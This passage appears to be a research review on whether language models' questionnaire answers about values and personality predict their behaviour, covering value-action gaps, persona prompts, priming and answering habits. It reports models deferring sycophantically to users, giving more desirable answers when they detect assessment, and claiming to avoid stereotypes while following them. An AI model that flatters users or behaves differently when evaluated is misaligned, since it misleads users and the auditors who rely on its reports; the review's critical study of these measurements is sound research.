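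The researchers' figures show that every identity moved the replies in a consistent direction, towards benevolence, universalism and self-direction and away from achievement, power, stimulation and tradition. The changes for the male and female identities had a cosine similarity with each other of about 0.93, as did those for the right-wing and left-wing identities. The researchers nevertheless describe the changes as incoherent, because the male identity gave a similarity of −0.59 and the female one +0.62, with a similar contrast between right-wing (−0.69) and left-wing (+0.65).

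Men and women differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so a model that changes in the same way for both identities will match one group and contradict the other, which makes a near-zero average almost inevitable. The models may have responded only to being given an identity, regardless of which one, or a large shared response could have obscured a smaller, accurate difference between the identities. Comparing the male identity directly with the female one, instead of comparing each with the model's usual behaviour, would remove the shared response.

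The prewritten replies also limit this test more than they limit the comparison of profiles. A model told to be over 80 might mention its grandchildren or give more cautious advice, but the researchers measured only the probability of replies that were not written with that identity in mind. The result is good evidence that a model's imitation of a group can look better on questionnaires than on another measure, but it does not show that the identities had no realistic effect on what the models would write.

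### Choosing an action

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared the values that seven models stated with the actions they chose. The researchers combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, religion and health, to make 132 settings. For each setting and each of 56 narrower values from Schwartz's theory, including loyalty and social power, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that rejected it, making 14,784 actions in all. The seven models stated whether they agreed with each value in each setting and, separately, chose one of the two actions. The researchers averaged the answers over eight wordings of each question.

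The main result is an F1 score, which here measures agreement about the values a model rejects. If a model both disagrees with the value and chooses the action against it in d cases, and its statement and action conflict in m cases, then

F1 = 2d / (2d + m).

A score of 1 means no conflicts. Average scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini, and the researchers conclude that stated values align poorly with actions.

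Statement and action conflicted in only 14 to 19 per cent of 7,392 combinations of a value and a setting, which gives a more favourable impression than the F1 score. The F1 score is low because it leaves out every case where a model endorses a value and acts on it, and models endorsed most values. A model that endorses and acts on 80 of 100 values, rejects 5 in both word and action, and is inconsistent about 15 would have an F1 score of (2 × 5) / (2 × 5 + 15), or 0.40, although its actions match its statements 85 per cent of the time.

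Some of that 85 per cent agreement would be expected by chance. If a model endorsed 75 per cent of the values and chose the supporting action 75 per cent of the time, both at random, its statements and choices would match in 62.5 per cent of cases. A model's statements therefore seem to help predict its choices, but much of the agreement comes from models endorsing popular values in both tasks. Errors in the dataset may also cause some conflicts. When people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 actions, they judged 88 per cent to be correct.

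Both tasks are closed-ended, so the study does not show whether stated values predict written advice. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing models in free dialogue.

### Writing advice

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested written advice with a method called VALDI. They collected 4,941 situations in which a user seeks guidance and removed explicit mentions of values. For each situation, a model stated whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or be neutral about each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote advice, once directly and once after reasoning in four steps. An LLM judge identified which values the advice encouraged and which it discouraged.

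GPT-4o, which answered all the situations, scored 0.45 for agreement between its statements and its advice when it replied directly and 0.42 when it reasoned first. The score averages three F1 scores, one each for encouraging, neutral and discouraging labels, and random labels would score about 0.30. Three other models answered about 500 of the situations. Reasoning lowered the score by about 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B but raised it by 0.02 for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers use the term "pseudo-deliberation" for cases where a model reasons about its values but does not act on them.

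Much of this gap may arise because the advice omits values the model endorsed, rather than contradicting them. A model can easily endorse several values, but useful advice cannot discuss everything, and the researchers score any value the advice doesn't mention as neutral. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job for a start-up, and the model states that advice should encourage self-direction, security, achievement and benevolence. If it then writes only about savings and independence, the judge counts achievement and benevolence as mismatches, even though nothing in the advice contradicts them.

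The study's other measure, a distance, partly separates omissions from contradictions. It counts one point when a value moves from encouraged to neutral (an omission) and two when it moves from encouraged to discouraged (a contradiction). GPT-4o's average distance for direct replies was 0.1685 of the maximum, or about 3.4 points out of 20 per situation. That could mean three or four omissions, or one contradiction and one or two omissions. The study could distinguish these possibilities by reporting how often advice discouraged a value that the model had said it should encourage.

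The judge introduces further error. Its agreement with human labels was 0.62 on a chance-corrected scale, compared with 0.75 to 0.81 between two people. But judging errors are not the whole explanation. When Rakshit and colleagues had language models revise GPT-4o's direct replies to fit its stated values, up to twice per reply, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.58. People who compared the two versions without knowing which was which chose the revised one as the better match in 65 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. GPT-4o's advice could therefore have reflected its stated values more fully. The comparisons did not assess whether the revised replies were better advice.

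### Inconsistency or sensitivity to circumstances

A gap between a general value and a particular act is not necessarily an inconsistency. In one conflict that Shen and colleagues treat as a potential risk, a model endorsed loyalty in the setting of religion in the United States but chose to criticise members of its religious group publicly when it disagreed with them, instead of supporting them "in every instance". Many loyal people would make the same choice. In another, a model rejected social power at work but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, which are normal parts of a manager's job.

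Values also conflict. An adviser who cares about both kindness and safety may have to be blunt with a friend who plans to drive home drunk. Rakshit and colleagues found that GPT-4o often considered achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. They call this suppression, but an adviser who considers a user's ambitions and decides that safety matters more has deliberated well.

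But sensitivity to circumstances does not explain every gap. Shen and colleagues named the same country and topic when they asked about a value and when they offered the actions, so a model that adapts to the setting should adapt both answers. Only the details of the actions could justify a difference. VALDI goes further by measuring the model's stated values in the exact situation where it gives advice. If the advice opposes a value that the model has just said it should encourage there, the conflict is hard to attribute to a difference between general values and a particular situation.

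The clearest test would be to ask a model that endorses loyalty whether to criticise its group in public, while varying both what the group has done and how the question is worded. If the model criticises the group for covering up abuse but not for a poor choice of music, however the question is worded, its loyalty is sensitive to circumstances. The model is inconsistent if its answer changes with a paraphrase or the order of the options but not with the seriousness of the offence.

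A researcher could also ask the model in advance when it would make an exception, then check whether it makes exceptions in those cases and not in others. This would guard against explaining away every mismatch afterwards, since a plausible reason can be found for almost any act. Common-sense exceptions are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Taubenfeld and colleagues found no dependable relationship between self-ratings and advice even after excluding the scenarios on which most people agreed.

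Averaging over many situations should even out sensible exceptions, but the rankings based on reply probabilities use as few as nine queries for some values.

A score may fail to predict behaviour because the model makes sensible exceptions or because it is erratic, and for forecasting, both failures are equally unhelpful. Describing the circumstances in the questions should improve predictions if the model responds to those circumstances consistently, but it won't help if the model's choices depend on the wording.

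## Comparing a model with itself across conversations and personas

Questionnaire scores can help an operator choose a model's system prompt, temperature or persona only if the scores change with the model's behaviour when these settings change. Scores on broad traits have not reliably done this. Questions about the task itself do better, but mostly when the model answers them just before doing the task. Some of the highest correlations come from persona prompts, but the prompt alone may explain them.

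### Broad traits and small changes of settings

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. They ran each test 27 times per model under varied settings. The models also did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. The Columbia Card Task measured risk-taking by having the model decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that a few carried penalties. For social bias, the model matched terms for two social groups with good and bad attributes. For honesty, it answered factual questions and stated its confidence twice, so the researchers could compare its confidence with its accuracy and see whether its confidence changed. For sycophancy, it judged moral dilemmas before and after a user gave the opposite opinion.

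For each model and task, the researchers then estimated whether higher trait scores went with more or less of the behaviour, and compared the direction with findings about people. For example, more self-regulation should go with less risk-taking. About 24 per cent of the associations were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those matched the direction found in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

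If no trait were related to any task, only about 5 per cent of the associations would be significant. Some scores may therefore contain information about behaviour without following the human pattern, although treating similar runs as independent would also produce too many significant results. A relationship opposite to the human one could still help predict behaviour if it reappeared in new data. Han and colleagues tested for agreement with the human direction, so their results do not show whether such relationships would reappear.

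The largest Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, had associations that ran in the human direction 82 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was the only model whose confidence interval excluded 50 per cent, the rate expected by chance. If 12 independent models were all at chance, at least one would have an interval entirely above 50 per cent about 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.975¹²), so the Qwen result could easily be luck.

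Broad traits predict single acts weakly in people too, but this does not fully explain the study's result. If the true correlation were 0.20, a study with 27 runs would find a significant correlation only about one time in six, but its estimate would still have the right sign about 84 per cent of the time. That is well above the 45 to 62 per cent that Han and colleagues found for the six traits.

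A more serious objection is that changing the temperature and system prompt may produce almost no real variation in the scores. Kocielnik and colleagues, an overlapping team, later gave models the Big Five Inventory twice under each combination of settings. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.10 for neuroticism and between 0.01 and 0.07 for the other four traits, so nearly all the variation within a model was noise. Even at a reliability of 0.10, the highest of these, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.20 × √0.10, or about 0.06. An estimate from 27 runs would then have the right sign only about 62 per cent of the time. Noise in the behaviour would lower both figures further. Han and colleagues' results are therefore hard to distinguish from those a human-like relationship would produce under these conditions.

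Kocielnik and colleagues argue that noise does not explain why Big Five scores failed to predict behaviour, because the items for each trait had a high Cronbach's alpha when models adopted personas. But the models rated all 44 items in a single block, so a model that happened to rate itself slightly more open on the early items could have matched its later ratings to them. That would raise alpha without making the score repeatable across conversations.

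### Questions about the task itself

Kocielnik and colleagues designed their 2026 study to answer both objections. They tested 11 models on the same four kinds of behaviour, but added questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which ask about a specific act. They described two strategies for each task, such as a loss-averse and a gain-seeking strategy for the card game, or independent judgement and deferring to the user when uncertain for sycophancy. The model rated statements about one strategy from 1 to 7, such as "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently", then carried out the task in the same conversation. The researchers did not tell it to act on its answers. They scored how closely its behaviour matched the strategy in the questions. They tested each strategy under 27 combinations of settings, which gave 54 pairs of scores per task for each model.

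Across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, ratings and behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average, not far below the 0.47 between people's intentions and behaviour. Including the implicit-bias task lowers the average to 0.25. No Big Five trait correlated with behaviour above 0.07 on any task. Three of the 88 Big Five tests were significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance, and only one of the three was in the expected direction.

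Part of the specific questions' advantage comes from the study design, because these questions also suggest a strategy to the model. Models turned over 8.1 cards on average after questions about a loss-averse strategy and 18.9 after questions about a gain-seeking one. Big Five items suggest no strategy, so they cannot change behaviour in this way. Kocielnik and colleagues accept this imbalance because they wanted to test specificity itself. To find out whether the ratings matter or only the mention of a strategy, a researcher would have to describe the strategy to the model without asking for ratings.

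The 54 results per model are also less informative than they appear. For every task except the card game, they form two clusters, one for each strategy, so the correlation in effect depends on a single comparison between the two. Suppose a model rates its intention to judge independently at 6 and its intention to defer at 4. After the questions about independence it never changes its answer, a match of 100 per cent, and after those about deferring it defers in 40 per cent of dilemmas, a match of 40 per cent. The correlation is then close to +1, even if ratings and behaviour are unrelated within each cluster. If the two ratings were swapped and the behaviour stayed the same, the correlation would be close to −1.

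The correlation between attitude and behaviour differs widely between models. On the honesty task, it was 0.97 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.73 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same developer. The average honesty correlation is 0.67, with a published interval of 0.63 to 0.72, but that interval reflects only the number of runs. An interval based on the spread between the 11 models is about 0.25 to 0.88. For sycophancy, the average is 0.47 and the equivalent interval is about −0.02 to 0.77, so the average for other models could be close to zero.

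In a check that removes the clusters, Kocielnik and colleagues subtracted the rating of one strategy from the rating of the other for each combination of settings, did the same for behaviour, and correlated the differences. The correlation for risk-taking rose from 0.22 to 0.46, which is good evidence that a larger preference for one strategy went with a larger change in behaviour. Some of that correlation may reflect differences between models, because the check pools all 11. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.02. They consider the check unsuitable for honesty because its two strategies, reporting calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable, are not opposites.

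### Common cause or priming

A correlation within one conversation could have two explanations. One is a common cause, meaning that something stable in the model, such as an effect of its training, shapes both its answers and its actions. The other is priming, in which the questions and answers remain in the conversation and the model continues in line with them. An operator can use the questionnaire to forecast behaviour in deployment only if there is a common cause, because users do not begin by giving the model a questionnaire.

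To separate the explanations, Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations under the same settings. The task conversation no longer mentioned a strategy, so a high correlation would mostly mean that the model gave higher ratings to the strategy it followed anyway. As a further check, the last two columns of the table show how strongly the questionnaire scores and the behaviour each correlated between the shared and separate conversations.

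| Task and type of question | One conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of scores | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy, intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking, intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias, intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

A link between scores and behaviour could disappear because the model answers the questionnaire differently the second time or because it behaves differently without the questionnaire, so the consistency check is needed to tell these apart. For sycophancy, the scores stayed fairly consistent but the behaviour did not, as priming predicts. On average, models gave way to the user in 0 per cent of dilemmas after questions about independent judgement, 43 per cent after questions about deferring, and 55 per cent when no questionnaire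 came first.

In three models, the behaviour almost reversed when the questionnaire was not in the same conversation, with consistency scores close to −0.9 or below (−0.96 for Qwen3 235B). A safety audit that put the questionnaire and the task in one conversation could therefore approve a model that gives in to most users.

Even an unrelated questionnaire changed behaviour. After the Big Five Inventory, models gave way to the user in 17 per cent of dilemmas instead of 55 per cent, and turned over 13.2 cards instead of 8.9. Any questionnaire placed before a task in the same conversation is therefore likely to alter the behaviour it is meant to predict.

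Honesty provides the best evidence for a common cause, since its average correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 in separate conversations. But for most of the models tested, attitudes to reporting confidence honestly did not predict how they reported it. In separate conversations the correlation was 0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.95 for Qwen3 235B and 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, while seven of the other eight models were at 0.15 or below. Those three models contribute about four-fifths of the total on the transformed scale that the researchers used for averaging.

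Averaged over all four tasks, the correlation stayed positive in separate conversations only for Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.65). It was near zero for five models and significantly negative for four. Qwen3 235B's average fell from 0.72 in shared conversations to −0.14 in separate ones, despite its high correlation for honesty. The implicit-bias task lowers the averages in both settings, so it does not explain the fall.

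A correlation that persists across separate conversations cannot come from earlier answers, but it may still have a superficial common cause, such as the system prompt. Both conversations used the same one, which was "You are a helpful assistant", "Respond to instructions" or empty. Kocielnik and colleagues note that these prompts can shift attitudes to a strategy. They also treat the case for a common cause in the honesty task as provisional, partly because the check on the two clusters does not work for that task.

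### The implicit-bias task

The average of 0.40 leaves out a task with one of the strongest relationships, which was negative. In this task, the model assigns each word in a list, such as "peace" or "violence", to one of two groups, for example Black or White. The more its choices follow stereotypes, the higher its bias score. Beforehand, the model answers questions about its intention to categorise either without bias or quickly and intuitively. The correlation between intention and matching behaviour was −0.59 when the questions and task were in the same conversation and −0.66 when they were in separate ones.

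Kocielnik and colleagues treat the implicit-bias task differently from the others, counting a negative correlation as agreement with theory. They reason that the theory of planned behaviour covers deliberate acts, while the human version of the test measures automatic associations that people cannot fully control, and that people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. They report that 41 of 77 combinations of model, task and type of question showed a significant correlation in the direction they expected from theory. Eight of those 41 are negative correlations on the implicit-bias task, and if they are not counted as successes, the share falls from 53 to 43 per cent.

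The reversal is hard to justify as a prediction. In people, stated attitudes and implicit bias usually correlate at about 0.15 to 0.25, and negative correlations are uncommon. The researchers also describe the task as a negative control, which should show no link of the kind they expected elsewhere. No result could count against the theory if a positive correlation would fit the usual human finding, a null result would fit the control, and a negative correlation would fit suppression.

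It is also unclear why the task wouldn't count as deliberate behaviour for a language model. The human test relies on reaction times, but the model only writes a list, and it could divide the words evenly if it followed its stated intention.

The two clusters suggest a simpler explanation for the negative correlation than the researchers' view that models with stronger intentions to avoid bias produce more of it. A model might rate unbiased categorisation at 6 and intuitive categorisation at 3, but sort words by stereotype whichever strategy the questions mention. Its behaviour would then match the strategy it rated lower, making the correlation strongly negative even though its intentions had no effect on its bias. This explanation is supported by two results: behaviour barely changed between the two strategies, and comparing the strategies within each setting left a correlation of only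 0.16.

Either way, a model that says it intends to avoid stereotypes may still follow them, and its answers would mislead anyone who relied on them. The average of 0.40 is reasonable for testing the theory within its intended scope. For an auditor who wants to know whether specific questions can replace tests of behaviour, 0.25 is fairer, because a biased answer matters to users whether or not a psychologist would call it deliberate.

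### Personas in conversation and in choices

Personas should change a model's behaviour more than small changes of settings do. The strongest evidence that questionnaire scores track these changes comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), which examined 18 models. The study shaped each trait at nine levels, using prompts built from 104 adjectives such as "energetic" and "unenergetic". Questionnaire scores tracked the traits inferred from social media posts that a model wrote under the same prompts. Kocielnik and colleagues accept that the correlations in studies of this kind are high and real, but doubt that they extend to behaviour such as sycophancy, which depends heavily on the conversation.

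Serapio-García and colleagues also tested validity in a narrower sense. They gave the models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, the 44-item inventory and 11 tests of related qualities. To vary the answers, they used several wordings of the instructions and short biographies about such things as keeping a saltwater aquarium, collecting 1,250 sets of answers per model. They said the Big Five scores had criterion validity if they correlated with the 11 tests as strongly as they do in people. But those tests were also questionnaires, so only the posts provide evidence about open-ended behaviour.

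*A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, refers to the style in which models respond. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, an article from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García claims more broadly that the method can test how well an evaluation predicts behaviour in the real world, but posts that models write on request are a limited test of that claim.

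In *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared chatbots' self-reports with the impressions of people who had talked to them, a criterion closer to ordinary use. They wrote 100 personality prompts. Each prompt contained five adjectives for one end of one Big Five trait, all strengthened with "extremely". They combined each prompt with each of five tasks, including job interviews, travel planning and emotional support, to make 500 GPT-4o chatbots. Each chatbot answered three Big Five questionnaires and then talked with one person, who rated its personality on a 15-item questionnaire and also rated the experience.

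The three questionnaires agreed closely with one another (average correlation about 0.85). They agreed much less with people's impressions, except on agreeableness. The table also gives people's average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of the chatbots prompted to show a low or high level of each trait.

| Trait | Rating, low prompt | Rating, high prompt | Correlation of self-report with people's ratings |
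|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1.69 | 4.11 | 0.58 |
| Neuroticism | 1.79 | 2.76 | 0.33 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.55 | 4.14 | 0.24 |
| Openness | 3.29 | 3.75 | 0.23 |
| Extraversion | 3.27 | 4.00 | 0.20 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires have low validity, but a correlation of 0.58 would be unusually high for a personality questionnaire in people. The lower correlations are also partly due to noise, because each chatbot had only one rater. For instance, if one person's rating of extraversion had a reliability of 0.25, correcting for it would raise the correlation of 0.20 to 0.40.

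The self-reported trait scores did not predict whether people enjoyed the conversation. Their correlations with user experience ranged from −0.17 to 0.17 across traits and tasks, while the traits that people perceived in the chatbot correlated with their experience at up to 0.76. This comparison somewhat favours the perceived traits, because the same person rated both the personality and the experience, and someone who liked a chatbot would probably rate it well on both.

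Personas had less effect when the behaviour measured was a choice. Han and colleagues used three kinds of prompt to make models agreeable or self-regulated, then tested how well questionnaire scores or behaviour could identify the runs with a persona. For agreeableness, a one-standard-deviation rise in the questionnaire score multiplied the odds that the run had a persona by at least 37. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by between 0.95 and 1.38, depending on the kind of prompt. For self-regulation, the score again identified the persona, but risk-taking did not. In the summary of the version presented at ICML 2026, Han and colleagues claim only that personality prompts affect what models do much less than what they report. This fits their results better than a claim of no effect would, because one of the sycophancy results was significant.

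Kocielnik and colleagues used 30 personas that did not name a trait, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. The personas made the questionnaire scores more repeatable. For openness, the correlation between conversations rose from 0.01 to 0.61. But in separate conversations, the link between questionnaire and behaviour barely changed for risk-taking (0.12 to 0.10), fell for honesty (0.53 to 0.38) and rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy. No model without a positive link gained one. Better reliability alone therefore did not produce predictive validity. However, there is no obvious reason why these personas should differ in sycophancy, and if they did not change the relevant behaviour, the scores had little to predict.

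Persona prompts can still affect more than style. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that personality prompts change models' performance on tasks, but this does not show that a questionnaire could have predicted the change. Similarly, the demographic identities in the study of prewritten replies shifted both measures without making them agree.

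### Whether a persona test validates the questionnaire

A prompt that describes a model as extremely talkative will probably make it agree with "is talkative" and also make it write like a talkative person. The score and the text then correlate because both follow the same instruction. Suppose the level of the trait in the prompt correlates at 0.9 with the score and at 0.7 with the trait in the text. If the score and the text have no other connection, they will correlate at

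0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

The researcher could have predicted the text better from the prompt (0.7) than from the questionnaire, even though this would look like excellent predictive validity.

The results from Zou and colleagues fit this explanation. Self-reports matched people's impressions best for agreeableness, the trait where the prompts changed those impressions most. The same pattern appears across tasks for conscientiousness. In the public service task, people's ratings were 1.14 points higher with the high prompt than with the low prompt, and their correlation with self-report was 0.44. The difference was 0.03 points and the correlation 0.03 in guided learning, compared with −0.04 and −0.03 in social support. Each rating is an average over only ten chatbots, but the questionnaires seem to have predicted people's impressions mainly where the prompt had taken effect, and their scores did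 not show where the prompt had failed.

Prompts with extreme wording also make a questionnaire seem more predictive than it would be in normal use. If the correlation is 0.70 across prompts ranging from "extremely" low to "extremely" high, it falls to about 0.24 when the personas an operator is considering vary only a quarter as much. This estimate uses the same formula that describes the effect of too little variation between models.

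Persona tests are still informative. If a score failed to change when a prompt made a model's writing much more agreeable, the questionnaire would be useless for detecting that change, so passing the test is a minimum requirement. The relevant comparison is how much the score adds to what the prompt already reveals. A researcher can test this by comparing chatbots with equally strong prompts and checking whether those with higher scores also show more of the trait. Statistically, this is the partial correlation,

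(r − a × b) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

where r is the correlation between score and text, a is the correlation between prompt and score, and b is the correlation between prompt and text. In the example it is zero. If r were 0.75 instead of 0.63, it would be about 0.39, and the questionnaire would have detected something that the prompt did not reveal.

Another test is to look at traits that the persona prompt does not mention. When Han and colleagues told models to be self-regulated, the models also rated themselves as less agreeable, less open and much more conscientious. An operator would want to know whether such a persona is less agreeable with users. If these unplanned changes in scores predicted unplanned changes in conversations, it would be much less likely that the scores and behaviour matched only because both followed the wording of the prompt.

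## Learned answer patterns

A persona prompt can make a model's questionnaire answers coherent even if the answers reflect nothing beyond the prompt. Training on how respondents answer such items can do the same by producing a learned answer pattern, a regularity in the model's answers that need not extend to its other behaviour. Coherent answers, such as agreement with every statement about kindness, can therefore come from this pattern rather than from the stable tendency that researchers often take them to show.

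### Five explanations

The Big Five Inventory measures agreeableness with items such as "has a forgiving nature" and the reverse-keyed "tends to find fault with others". A model that agrees with the first and disagrees with the second may be agreeable, but it may also have memorised the inventory, including its scoring key. It may pick whichever answer sounds better, or keep its answers consistent because it detects that both items concern agreeableness. Instruction tuning may also have taught it to describe itself as a kind assistant.

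Reverse-keyed items are good at exposing only one kind of learned pattern, a habitual response such as agreeing with everything. A model with this habit would agree with both an item and its reverse-keyed version. If the questionnaire had no reverse-keyed items, the model's answers would look coherent.

| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart | Best test |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised items | Answers become less coherent when the wording is new, even if the meaning is equally obvious | Compare published items with new ones that are just as easy to recognise |
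| Habits of answering | The model agrees with an item and its reverse, or its answer changes with the position of the options | Balance ordinary and reverse-keyed items, and reverse the order of the options |
| Desirable answers | Answers follow how good each statement sounds, whatever it measures | Make the model choose between equally desirable statements |
| Recognition of the construct | Answers become less coherent when the construct is hidden, even for traits that are neither good nor bad | Hide the construct without changing how desirable or how familiar the items are |
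| Self-description from instruction tuning | The pattern appears or strengthens after tuning, and survives new wording and free answers | Compare a model before and after tuning |

These explanations can work together. A published questionnaire has a scoring key but no correct answers, so something else must lead a model that has memorised it to favour one answer over another. Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Jongwook Han found evidence that models have memorised popular inventories, but when Contreras wrote 240 new statements, the answers to them still formed highly coherent groups that barely predicted behaviour.

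### Agreeing with an item and its reverse

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that language models tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of content. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people. For each respondent, they reversed the answers to reverse-keyed items, as is standard, then subtracted the average of the reversed answers from the average of the others. Someone who answers "strongly agree" to everything averages 1 on the reversed answers and 5 on the others, a difference of 4, while someone who answers consistently gets about 0.

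People had an average agree bias close to 0. GPT-4's bias was 0.6, which was higher than that of 89 per cent of people but not statistically significant. The other two models had a bias of 1.5, which would be very unusual for a person (p < 0.005).

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found that such habits account for most of the differences between models' raw answers. They gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, with each item in a fresh conversation, and used the answers of 20,993 people for comparison. If F is a respondent's average answer to the ordinary items for a trait and R the average answer to the reverse-keyed ones, before any reversal, then on a five-point scale

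trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2, and bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3.

A model that averages 4 on both the ordinary and the reverse-keyed items has a trait level of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1. A model that averages 4.5 on the ordinary items and 1.5 on the reverse-keyed ones has a trait level of 4.5 and no bias.

Among people, the correlation between F and R ranged from −0.69 to −0.82, depending on the trait, because people who agreed with statements like "I worry about things" tended to disagree with their opposites. Among models, the correlations ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. If F and R vary by the same amount, bias accounts for a share (1 + r) / 2 of the variation, where r is the correlation between them. This roughly matches the shares Meyer and colleagues report, which are 81 to 90 per cent for models and 9 to 16 per cent for people.

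Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item, but the correlations stayed positive when these models were excluded. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The ten proprietary models were less biased on average than the open ones, but their correlations were still positive. Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so a general tendency to please doesn't explain the bias.

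These results are less damaging to questionnaire scores than they first appear, because normal scoring removes much of the bias. If a proportion p of the items are reverse-keyed, the final score is

score = trait + (1 − 2p) × bias.

For neuroticism, 27 of the 60 items are reverse-keyed, so only a tenth of the bias remains in the score. With a correlation of 0.68 between F and R, bias accounts for 84 per cent of the variation in raw answers but only about 5 per cent of the variation in scores. Without reverse-keyed items, it would account for 84 per cent of both.

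The same calculation shows how much a habit of agreeing can weaken prediction. Suppose the trait correlates with behaviour at 0.50 and the habit is unrelated to behaviour. Scores would then correlate with behaviour at 0.50 × √0.16 = 0.20 if no items were reverse-keyed, but at about 0.49 with the neuroticism items. A habit of agreeing is therefore a good explanation for poor prediction by a one-sided questionnaire, but not by a balanced one.

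The Portrait Values Questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items, so this problem affects comparisons of raw scores between models. It matters less for profile comparisons, because adding half a point to all ten value scores doesn't change their order.

After Meyer and colleagues separated out the bias, most models scored near the midpoint of every trait. A questionnaire can predict little about how models' behaviour differs if the models hardly differ on what it measures, no matter how it is scored.

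A model's answering habits can also affect measures of its behaviour. Meyer and colleagues studied 29 scales and tasks, including choices between lotteries, where a model might pick option B whether B is the risky lottery or the safe one. They report that a test's apparent reliability depended almost entirely on how many of its items were ones where the habit and the trait would lead to different answers. If the same habit raises scores on both a questionnaire and a task, the scores will correlate even if the model has no stable attitude to risk. Free writing does not have this problem because the model is not choosing from a set of options.

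### Order, wording and forced options

Answers can also change with the order of the questions. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than two million responses, mainly from 25 open models. They shuffled the questions in the Big Five Inventory and in a 27-item questionnaire about darker traits, such as narcissism, into 250 different orders. In most of the experiments they set the temperature to zero to minimise random variation. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same item had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

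That figure is for single items, and each trait score is the average of about nine items. If the changes were independent across items, the standard deviation of a trait score would be about 0.3 / √9 = 0.1, about a third of the spread between models that Contreras found for deference. But if a new order moves all the items for a trait in the same direction, averaging does not cancel out the changes.

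The order of questions matters only when earlier questions and answers stay in the conversation. Tosato and colleagues found that keeping them there made the four largest models they tested this way more consistent and 19 smaller models less consistent. Large models may become more consistent because they match new answers to their earlier ones.

The same researchers wrote 100 paraphrases of each item. In the smaller models, paraphrasing caused no more variation than reordering, but in the four largest it caused significantly more. This fits the memorisation explanation if larger models have memorised more of the published wording. But slight differences in meaning between the paraphrases could have the same effect, especially if larger models are more sensitive to them.

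Two other results count against the idea that tuning gives models a fixed self-description that they repeat. Answers usually varied more when models reasoned before answering, because the models reached different conclusions on different runs. Rewording the items to suit language models, such as changing "is depressed, blue" to "focuses on negative aspects", did not make the answers more stable. However, Tosato and colleagues did not measure behaviour, so their results do not show whether it varies too.

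A questionnaire also forces a model to choose an option. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) reports that eight models refused to answer nearly half the items on standard self-assessment tests. In the same year, Röttger and colleagues found that answers to political tests changed when prompts no longer forced models to pick an option. Han and colleagues cite that study as evidence that answers to survey prompts often differ from open-ended behaviour.

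Refusals have since become rare in some studies, including Contreras's, but a numerical answer is not evidence that the model has an opinion. If a model leans neither way on a question, a preference for a particular position on the scale can determine its answer. Einwiller and colleagues' later comparison of open and closed-ended questionnaires suggests, but does not establish, that making models choose from fixed options can also make their answers less predictive of behaviour.

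### Desirable answers

Balancing a questionnaire with reverse-scored items does not correct for a tendency to choose answers that sound good. A model with this tendency will agree with "has a forgiving nature" and disagree with "tends to find fault with others", just as an agreeable respondent would.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues in which models detected that they were being assessed and gave more desirable answers to Big Five questionnaires. Okada and colleagues tested nine newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model adopted 50 personas and answered the questionnaires twice as each, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression.

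When told to make a good impression, all nine models shifted their Likert-scale scores in the desirable direction on all five traits, and all 45 changes were statistically significant. This shows that models can identify desirable answers and give them on request, but not how far their ordinary answers already lean that way. It is not a direct replication of Salecha and colleagues' finding, because the models were told to look good.

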